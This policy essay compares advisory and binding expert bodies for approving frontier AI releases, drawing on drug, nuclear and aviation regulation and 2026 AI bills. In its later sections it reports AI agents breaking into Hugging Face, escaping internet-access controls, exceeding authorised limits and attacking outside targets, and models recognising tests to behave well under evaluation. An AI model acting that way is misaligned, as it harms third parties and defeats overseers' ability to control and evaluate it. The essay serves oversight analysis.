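The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the commerce secretary and Anthropic's draft leaves it to a judge, neither of whom is likely to be an expert on AI. Lawmakers could give experts a larger role. In other fields, they have tried at least four ways of dividing power between experts and the people accountable for the decision.

### Four arrangements

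The weakest arrangement is advice that officials may ignore, as with the FDA's drug committees. Their members, mostly outside doctors and scientists, discuss a drug in public and usually vote on it. Federal rules leave the next step to the FDA commissioner's "sole discretion" (FindLaw, *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*). For drugs, the agency can also choose whether to consult a committee (RAPS, *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*).

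Under the second arrangement, officials may reject the advice but must explain why in public. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), comes close to this. In 2025, the NRC had to refer applications to certify a reactor design to the committee, as CustomsMobile's *Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* shows. For licence renewals, the NRC's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* requires any committee report to be placed on the record and, apart from classified parts, made public. Neither rule requires the NRC to publish a reply. Its senior staff normally reply in writing, but mostly by custom. Congress set a stricter requirement for the recommendations of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The energy secretary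 must publish a statement accepting or rejecting them.

In the third arrangement, the expert body advises and someone else decides. When a company wants to sell certain medicines across the EU, a committee at the European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to give an opinion, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. The European Commission then makes the legally binding decision, normally within 67 days, and must explain in detail any departure from the opinion. It almost always follows the agency, but this second step can still cause delay. The agency recommended the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in November 2024, but the Commission asked the agency to consider newer safety information and did not approve the drug until April 2025.

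The EU's AI Act uses a looser version of this arrangement. It creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The Commission must make a decision after an opinion on a medicine, but after an alert it can choose whether to use its powers, which include restricting or recalling a model.

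Under the last arrangement, the expert body's own decision has legal force. The NRC's commissioners have this power, since nobody may run a commercial reactor without their licence. China's internet regulator has the same power over public chatbots.

| Arrangement | Example | What happens if the experts object |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that officials may ignore | FDA drug committees | The FDA can approve the drug anyway |
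| Advice that officials answer in public | Reactor safeguards committee | The NRC can issue the licence, but the objection is public and staff normally reply |
| Advice that leads to someone else's decision | European Medicines Agency | The Commission decides, and must explain any departure |
| The same, but at the decision-maker's option | AI Act scientific panel | The Commission may investigate and act |
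| A decision with legal force | NRC commissioners | The reactor cannot run |

### How often does the FDA overrule its advisers?

The FDA's advisory committees offer the best evidence of what advice without legal force can achieve, because researchers have compared their votes with the agency's later decisions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers.

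*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, of which 298 had votes that could be compared with an FDA action. The agency followed 262 of them, or 88%. But this time, when the FDA departed from the vote, it was usually more lenient than its advisers.

Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that the FDA followed 85% of recommendations from 88 meetings. In 2025, the only recent year that looks very different, the agency went against three of seven votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to show a trend.

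| Study | Years | Votes | Departures | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | 22% | 62 stricter, 21 more lenient |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | 12% | 10 stricter, 26 more lenient |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 | 15% | No overall breakdown |
| BioSpace (Jefferies count) | 2025 | 7 | 43% | 1 stricter, 2 more lenient |

The first two studies seem to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees, largely because the researchers checked at different times. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the FDA did within a year, while Daval and colleagues report new-drug results both a year after the vote and as of November 2022. After a year, the FDA looked strict because it had not approved 22 drugs that the committees supported and had approved only 8 that they opposed. By November 2022 it looked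 lenient because it had approved nearly all the drugs with positive votes and 20 of the 60 with negative votes. The median drug approved after a negative vote waited 700 days, against 74 days after a positive one. Some companies probably came back with better evidence after a negative vote, so approval didn't always mean that the FDA had overruled its advisers on the same facts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was most likely to disagree with its advisory committees about safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a drug. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that in 12 of 27 such cases, the agency went a year without taking a safety step its committee wanted. An AI regulator may likewise find it harder to act against a product already in use than to delay a new one.

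An 88% match does not prove that the advisers had much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the committees may have predicted what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may have set up meetings to get the answer it wanted. These figures are also limited as evidence about AI, because the committees advise a regulator that can keep a drug off the market. An AI evaluator advising a developer that was free to release its model would be advising the party with the most to lose by following the advice.

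### The power not to ask

The FDA has avoided asking for advice more often than it has rejected advice. According to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, it referred 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. This decline happened even though the agency has to give written reasons when it doesn't refer a new drug.

The number of meetings fell by another 65% from 2024 to 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*. A senior FDA official complained that the meetings were slow and expensive, and that some panellists hadn't done their reading. The committees returned to drug reviews in April 2026, and in September the FDA (2026) announced a search for new members and called the committees a cornerstone of its process. An advisory body is a weak check on an agency when its workload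 depends on who runs that agency.

Officials can also choose the advisers. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes the vote as a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest shortly beforehand, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The nuclear advisers have better protection, because Congress wrote their review into law. When President Trump ordered cuts to the NRC in May 2025, he told it to shrink the committee to the minimum the statute requires, but he could not abolish the committee by order.

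An AI law that relies on expert advice would need to specify which models the experts review, when they publish their advice, and who appoints them.

### How California's proposed regulator lost its powers

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that preceded SB 53, would have created a state body for frontier AI. No version let that body approve or block a model, but legislators repeatedly changed its other powers.

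Senator Scott Wiener's original text, from February 2024, would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Developers would have certified each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were following the law. The division would have reviewed those certificates, published summaries of its findings, issued guidance and charged fees. It would also have advised the attorney general on possible violations, and the attorney general could have asked a court to act before anyone was hurt.

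By July the division had moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, and could issue regulations changing which models the law covered. This power was binding, but it applied only to the law's scope.

In August legislators abolished the division, as Anthropic had requested the month before. Developers would send their compliance statements, no longer made under penalty of perjury, to the attorney general, whose office alone would routinely see their paperwork. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Legislators kept the board and expanded it to nine members, including experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Under the final bill, the agency needed the board's approval for its yearly rules on computing thresholds and audits, but the board had no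 say over any particular model.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than their use. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while the law would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large one. He also wanted rules that rested on evidence and could adapt as the technology changed. He mentioned the board in his veto message but did not object to its powers, so the veto is poor evidence about whether a governor would accept a more powerful body. SB 53 went back to pure advice on this point, with the technology department recommending updates to the definitions each year and the legislature deciding whether to make them.

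### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law published on 2 June 2026, proposes that the expert body advise. The law would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and would then recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

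The testing would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. OpenAI also wants outside auditors to check each large developer every year, and CAISI-certified organisations to periodically review that developer's most capable systems, including those it uses internally. Federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. In return, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that the plan differs from the White House's June order by making evaluation compulsory and giving the job to a civilian office instead of the NSA.

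In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the blueprint's mandatory evaluation is closer to an advisory one. She describes it as a well-funded government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. A developer that disagrees with CAISI can release the model and face only bad publicity and possible lawsuits. Khan thinks this would work for most of what the blueprint covers, but not for catastrophes, which lawsuits cannot undo.

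Her other main criticism is that models are released automatically at the deadline. If CAISI is overwhelmed, they go out unexamined, so "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". She would either fund CAISI well enough to keep up or replace automatic release with a limited extension. The American AI Security Act allows this, but a model is still deemed approved if the extension runs out without a decision.

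Khan also worries that Congress could override state laws in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop tests for risks such as loss of control, for which there is no accepted method. In the meantime, neither the state nor the federal rules would work. Because CAISI would write its methods with the developers, the developers would also help define what counts as dangerous. She grants that preventing a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim.

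OpenAI's tone became more urgent over the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's global affairs chief Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He said OpenAI would back serious bills even if it would have written them differently. But he referred readers to the June blueprint for the content of a federal law, and did not say that an evaluator should be able to block a release. OpenAI could therefore support mandatory rules and still keep the final decision on whether to release each model.

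### The case for each

An advisory system is faster mainly for the models that worry the evaluator, so speed, the usual argument for advice, is a weaker argument than it looks. If OpenAI's plan and an approval rule with deemed approval had the same deadline, a developer might have to wait equally long under either. But if the evaluator finds a problem, the developer can still release the model under OpenAI's plan, while under an approval rule it has to fix the problem or appeal.

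It may be easier to find good people to advise than to decide. Half of the voting members in the study by Chaudhry and colleagues were temporary members who joined particular meetings for their expertise. Few leading AI researchers would leave a well-paid job to become a regulator, but more might spend a few weeks a year on a panel. A body with legal power needs permanent staff, conflict-of-interest rules and procedures that will hold up in court. These requirements make it slower to set up, but also make it harder for a company to win by hiring the best-known expert. Frontier AI has so few independent experts that conflicts of interest will affect either kind of body.

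The best argument for an advisory role is accountability. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept in exchange for better medicine. Voters can remove a politician who gets that wrong. US constitutional law also limits how far Congress can give binding power to private experts or to officials outside the president's control. But under OpenAI's plan, the company that profits from the release makes the decision, not a politician. This fits awkwardly with OpenAI's own principle that private companies should not decide alone how society manages these risks.

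Politics can distort either system. Officials can ignore, replace or stop consulting advisers, as the FDA's record shows. A binding body gives politicians a stronger reason to interfere, because controlling it means controlling releases. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic is an example of a political appointee using binding power with no duty to get outside advice first. If an independent panel had published its view of the Amazon jailbreak, he could still have blocked Fable 5, but Congress would have had some way to judge his reasons. That suggests combining the two systems, so that experts publish their advice and an official must make the decision and explain it.

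### When advice can stop a release

An expert body's advice can influence other institutions even when the regulator rejects it. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although 10 of the 11 members of its advisory committee had voted against it, and several members resigned, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The following year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and in 2024 the manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued it. Medicare reviewed the evidence itself, so the committee's vote was not the only reason for its decision, but the public dispute made it easier to refuse wider coverage.

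Frontier AI has no buyer as dominant as Medicare, but insurers might charge more or refuse cover to a developer that released a model against CAISI's written advice. Large business customers might wait to adopt the model. In court, a victim could use the published warning to show that the developer had known about the danger. Under OpenAI's plan, complying with the law would not give a developer blanket protection from such claims. A favourable report can also help a developer in court, as evidence that it took care, even if the tests missed the danger.

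An expert body's advice is far more likely to stop a release if the body reports to someone with the power to stop it. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior official. The commerce secretary can send export-control letters like the one that took Fable 5 offline. If CAISI warned that a model was dangerous and the developer planned to release it anyway, the secretary could try to stop the release with a similar letter. Unless Congress closed off that option, it would be available whatever the new law said about CAISI's role. Developers know this, and most would probably fix the problem first.

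A developer can also promise in its published framework not to release a model while a serious CAISI objection is unresolved. SB 53 would make that promise enforceable, but only until the company changed it.

An expert body's advice would not stop a developer that is determined to release and thinks the government won't act. A company with few business customers and little to lose in court could publish a model's weights the day after a damning report, before the government had time to respond. In that case, advice would be enough only if the law also made the developer wait for a decision.

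## Which decisions should stay with the developer?

A law that makes developers wait for approval also has to settle who decides how much risk is acceptable, chooses the tests, runs them, judges the results, and monitors the model once people are using it. Frontier developers now do nearly all of this themselves, with whatever outside help they invite. Other industries have given some of these tasks to people outside the company, with mixed results.

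### Nuclear power: the operator argues, the regulator judges

Britain regulates nuclear plants through safety cases, which are written arguments that a reactor is safe. The company that runs the reactor writes the case, and chooses and carries out the analyses and experiments that support it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a public body, decides whether the argument holds, and the company needs its permission for important steps such as starting a new reactor. The company reviews the whole case about every ten years, and government inspectors visit between reviews.

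British law, rather than the company, sets the standard. The company must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator adds numerical targets. A new site should at least keep the chance of an accident that would kill 100 or more people below 1 in 100,000 a year, and the regulator generally stops pressing for improvements once the chance falls below 1 in 10 million a year.

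This arrangement suits frontier AI in one respect, because no official could write the right tests for every new model in advance. Under a safety case, the people who built the system do the detailed work and the regulator looks for flaws. But a bad safety case can look much like a good one. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had failed to deal with the hazard that caused the fire. An official review in 2009 blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. The review also criticised the independent adviser for not doing its job properly.

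The numerical targets would be hard to apply to AI because they depend on knowing how often parts such as pumps and valves fail.

### Aircraft: the maker's staff certify for the government

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft but may let a manufacturer's own employees check much of the design against them. Boeing paid about 1,500 people to work in a unit that could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, and about 45 FAA employees oversaw them.

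*Certified Safe*, which bases its AI scheme on FAA certification, calls the FAA process remarkably successful because US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019.

Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would probably destroy an aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but a failure with "major" effects may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots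 would react correctly within seconds. The FAA had set the limits, but Boeing's classification determined which one applied, and the limit for major failures was 10,000 times looser. AI developers' frameworks have a similar weakness, since the company that decides whether its model has reached a dangerous capability also decides which safeguards the model needs.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the system more powerful late in development, and no single document sent to the FAA explained how the finished version worked. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator. Boeing considered such a delay catastrophic but did not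 tell the FAA about the result. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees with delegated authority who answered perceived potential undue pressure from the company, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit and assigns FAA safety advisers to the unit's members. Managers who interfere with the members face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and the FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating a decision about a critical design feature. In February 2024, an expert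 panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit had reduced managers' chances to retaliate against its members but had not eliminated them.

The FAA lost track of one system on one aircraft model despite having decades of experience and a mature science of aircraft failure. An AI regulator that delegated as much as the FAA did would start without comparable experience or science.

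### The FRONTIER Act: evaluators with a government licence

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 U.S. House bill, would move much of the checking to independent evaluators. Only the largest developers would have to hire one.

To get a licence, an evaluator would submit a plan to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would describe the evaluator's benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, recommend fixes and check those fixes, and who would do the work. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the evaluator was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The evaluator would therefore choose the tests, and the government would approve its methods in general rather than for each model.

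A developer would have to give its evaluator timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It could impose only narrow security rules that protect its secrets, and the evaluator's report would have to describe any significant limit on access. The evaluation would cover models used inside the company as well as released ones.

The evaluator would also largely set the acceptable level of risk, because the bill requires it to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers but gives no numerical limit. Two evaluators with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions because one expected greater medical benefits from AI.

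The evaluator would report at least every six months, to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. If the developer received a report on 1 March, the process would run as follows:

- By 15 March, 14 days later, the developer tells the evaluator what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes.
- By 22 March, at most 7 days after that, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
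- By 31 March, the developer sends the under secretary the main findings and the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. An imminent catastrophic risk would also trigger the 72-hour referral to the commerce secretary.

The developer could be liable for up to $1 million a day for denying access or missing a deadline, but section 5 doesn't itself require the developer to make the fixes. The under secretary's regulations might require some of them. If they didn't, a developer could reply on 15 March that it planned to do nothing, receive a damning opinion a week later, and keep the model on the market unless the secretary intervened.

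The under secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if its plan was misleading, it strayed seriously from the plan, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a good enough fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception would give evaluators a strong reason to report weaknesses, but it might also tempt them to list every conceivable one, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

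The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill protects evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

### An office created in one sentence

Nearly all of this depends on the under secretary, a post the bill creates in a single sentence of its definitions. That sentence lets the commerce secretary appoint anyone, whereas the president appoints the other under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them. The bill gives the new office no budget and no power to pay technical experts more than ordinary government salaries. Its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers. An earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of CAISI,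 with $100 million a year for three years and more freedom in hiring.

The new office would have 180 days to write minimum standards for developers' frameworks, rules for licensing evaluators, and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new report. It would also have to set up confidential channels for incident reports. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, the deadlines would fall on 31 July. Even if the office licensed an evaluator that day, the largest developers would have until 31 July 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029.

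The duty to hire an evaluator begins only after the under secretary has licensed one with room for new clients, so an under secretary's office without money or staff could delay the system indefinitely. The commerce secretary would also choose the under secretary, who advises on emergency orders, so the department would have little independence if a secretary wanted to favour or punish a company. The sponsors could fix much of this by adding a budget for the office and Senate confirmation for the under secretary.

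### A regulator that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of outside body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices American brokerage firms. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

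His standards body would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This avoids the problems that a fixed computing threshold causes in other proposals. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, they would become an approval requirement: a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it was open-weight or came from abroad. The body would initially write its tests with the developers' help, then build up enough expertise to maintain its own secret tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

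According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on its board and hopes the watchdog can open before the end of the year. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman praised his plan.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all wanted a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Altman's support is a little surprising, because OpenAI's June blueprint denied CAISI any power to block a model. The three differed mainly over who would hold that power. Amodei favoured a government agency like the FAA, though the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October gave the power to a judge.

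The Trump administration was working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It aimed to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised orders, and would let both industries help set the standards. The article could not establish what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do. The SEC's role is an awkward question because its expertise is in financial markets and both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held.

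The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September created no such regulator. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, once chaired the SEC and so knows FINRA well. But he argued on 30 September that consumer-protection law, product-liability law and existing agencies could address harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He cited aviation as a technology that the country had promoted along with safety. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner, though, until the FAA has certified it.

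Three former officials and policy experts examined the FINRA idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the scandal over those ratings damaged public trust. FINRA guards against this kind of conflict of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, but critics worry that those members' loyalties can shift over time. The three experts also doubt that European and Asian allies would accept standards from an American body funded by American companies. Unlike a brokerage inspector's findings, an AI tester's findings can themselves be dangerous, and a body that saw every company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

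The table compares the four arrangements, using Hassabis's plan for the last column.

| Task | Safety case (British nuclear) | Delegated certification (US aircraft) | Licensed evaluators (FRONTIER Act) | Industry-funded body (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable risk | Law and regulator | FAA, though the maker classifies hazards | The bill in general terms, the evaluator in each case | The body |
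| Choose the tests | Operator | Maker, with FAA agreement | Evaluator, using methods the government has licensed | The body, at first with developers |
| Run the tests | Operator | Maker | Evaluator, alongside the developer's own tests | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories |
| Judge the results | Regulator | FAA, or the maker's staff on its behalf | Evaluator | The body |
| Watch afterwards | Operator, with inspections | Maker and airlines report, and the FAA can order fixes | Evaluator, with incident reports from the developer | Developers and the body together |

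### What developers did on their own in 2026

Approval requirements would not be worth the trouble if developers reliably stopped when they should. OpenAI has the best record of stopping. In September, it explained in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Later that month, an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and the Press Trust of India reported that it also paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. No law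 required OpenAI to shelve the model, and shelving a flagship model is expensive.

But most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI was slow to find out about the first incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, later reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was apparently referring to this break-in when she argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

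OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause could end. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the August pause. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its own framework. The company restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. These precautions may have been sensible, but no outside body had to approve them.

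In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, but it made the promise weakest under intense competition. Anthropic did pause some work in August, after disclosing that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

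Promises made since then are still voluntary. In September's accord, the companies agreed to have controls that stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Unlike Boeing's delegated staff, the embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised would work inside the company without being its employees. They would see problems early, while six-monthly reports might reveal them late. But they would have no power to stop a release, and a company could end the arrangement if it disliked their findings.

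### What outsiders can't easily know

Developers know their models far better than any regulator does. According to a Council on Foreign Relations publication, the people able to test frontier models have increasingly moved to private companies, and outside testers get access only when a company agrees, one release at a time. An agency could have full legal access to a model but no staff who know what to look for.

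The accidents of 2026 complicate this argument, because the developers did not know what their agents were doing. The accidents also happened during testing and training, which shows that testing can be dangerous. An outside body that ran its own hacking tests would need containment at least as good as a leading laboratory's, and the laboratories' containment had failed. This is a good reason to leave most testing on the developer's premises, with outsiders present.

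Models that behave differently under test are a harder problem. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could recognise evaluations. Given one conversation from a test and one from ordinary use, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Later models may be better at it. A model that recognises a test could behave well until it passes, whether or not anybody trained it to. The secret tests that Hassabis wants would stop a developer from training a model on the questions in advance, but the model might still recognise that it was being tested.

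Outside testers can nevertheless find a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber filters on a pre-release version of Astra and ran it in simulated networks. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack through a software supplier, against targets outside its task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web. Testers who suspect that a model behaves better when it is being tested can also study its written reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. Only the developer holds most of those records, so outsiders need a right to see them if they are to monitor a model after release.

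### Dividing the five tasks

It makes sense for the developer to keep running most of the tests and doing the first round of monitoring, since it has the computers, staff and data. Cheating on these tasks is also fairly easy to catch if an outsider can repeat a random sample. Choosing the tests works better as a shared task, as in *Certified Safe*, where the developer plans experiments to meet the regulator's requirements. This lets the regulator use the developer's knowledge while still deciding what has to be proved.

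People outside the company should set the acceptable risk, judge the results, and decide how dangerous a failure would be. The 737 MAX shows that the last of these is easy to overlook. Boeing's staff could get a weak system approved without falsifying a test, because they had classed its failure as minor enough to need less protection.

Opponents can fairly reply that an outside judge who understands the model less will make more mistakes, some of which will keep useful models off the market. An industry-funded body might attract better people than a government office, which is the best argument for Hassabis's plan. Under a Council on Foreign Relations proposal, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", so that the industry wouldn't control the standard.

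## How much power may lawmakers hand to a regulator or a private evaluator?

Almost every proposal for frontier AI asks a legislature to let someone else, such as a cabinet secretary, a commission, a panel of scientists or a private evaluator, decide which models are too dangerous. The US Constitution allows this within limits, several of which the Supreme Court has redrawn since 2022. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act fits within those limits fairly easily. A law giving a private body a veto would need careful drafting, and a federal AI commission that the president can't control is probably no longer constitutional.

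### How much guidance Congress has to give

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which may not hand it to anybody else. But no legislature can settle every detail. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about import duties, the Supreme Court let Congress leave decisions to officials as long as the law gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to satisfy, and the Court has struck down laws for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935.

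The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) kept the intelligible principle test. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress should have capped them. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the law told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which set both a floor and a ceiling, and specified who should benefit and which kinds of service qualified. A cap might have limited the agency less, since Congress could have set it at $5 trillion.

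Under the test, Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed them. The Supreme Court expects Congress to give more guidance for a decision that would "affect the entire national economy" than for a narrow technical one. Control over frontier models would be closer to the first kind.

The vaguest standard in the FRONTIER Act is the weighing of a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Evaluators would apply this standard, and the under secretary of commerce for AI security would use it to license the evaluators. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders without weighing benefits.

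The bill's general policy is clear enough, and it defines risk closely, but it doesn't define benefits. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $500 million. An evaluator that counted only $300 million of medical benefits would fail the model, while one that also counted $2 billion of business savings would pass it. Both would have followed the bill, so a court would struggle to decide whether the under secretary had broken the law by licensing either method.

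The standard would probably still survive. The Court has accepted phrases as loose as "public interest, convenience, and necessity", the old test for broadcasting licences. Opponents would argue that Congress may not announce vague aspirations and let an agency give them effect. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* attributes this argument to the challengers in that case. Three justices dissented there, so the argument has some support on the Court. Congress could weaken it by listing the benefits that count and requiring a written comparison.

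The bill gives much tighter guidance on coverage. When the under secretary raises a threshold, the new level must aim to cover only the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and must account for falling training costs and more efficient hardware. Congress could probably let the under secretary lower thresholds under the same criteria, so the ban on lowering them is a political choice. Supporters who worry about cheap but dangerous models could ask Congress to drop it.

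### Why an old statute is a weak foundation

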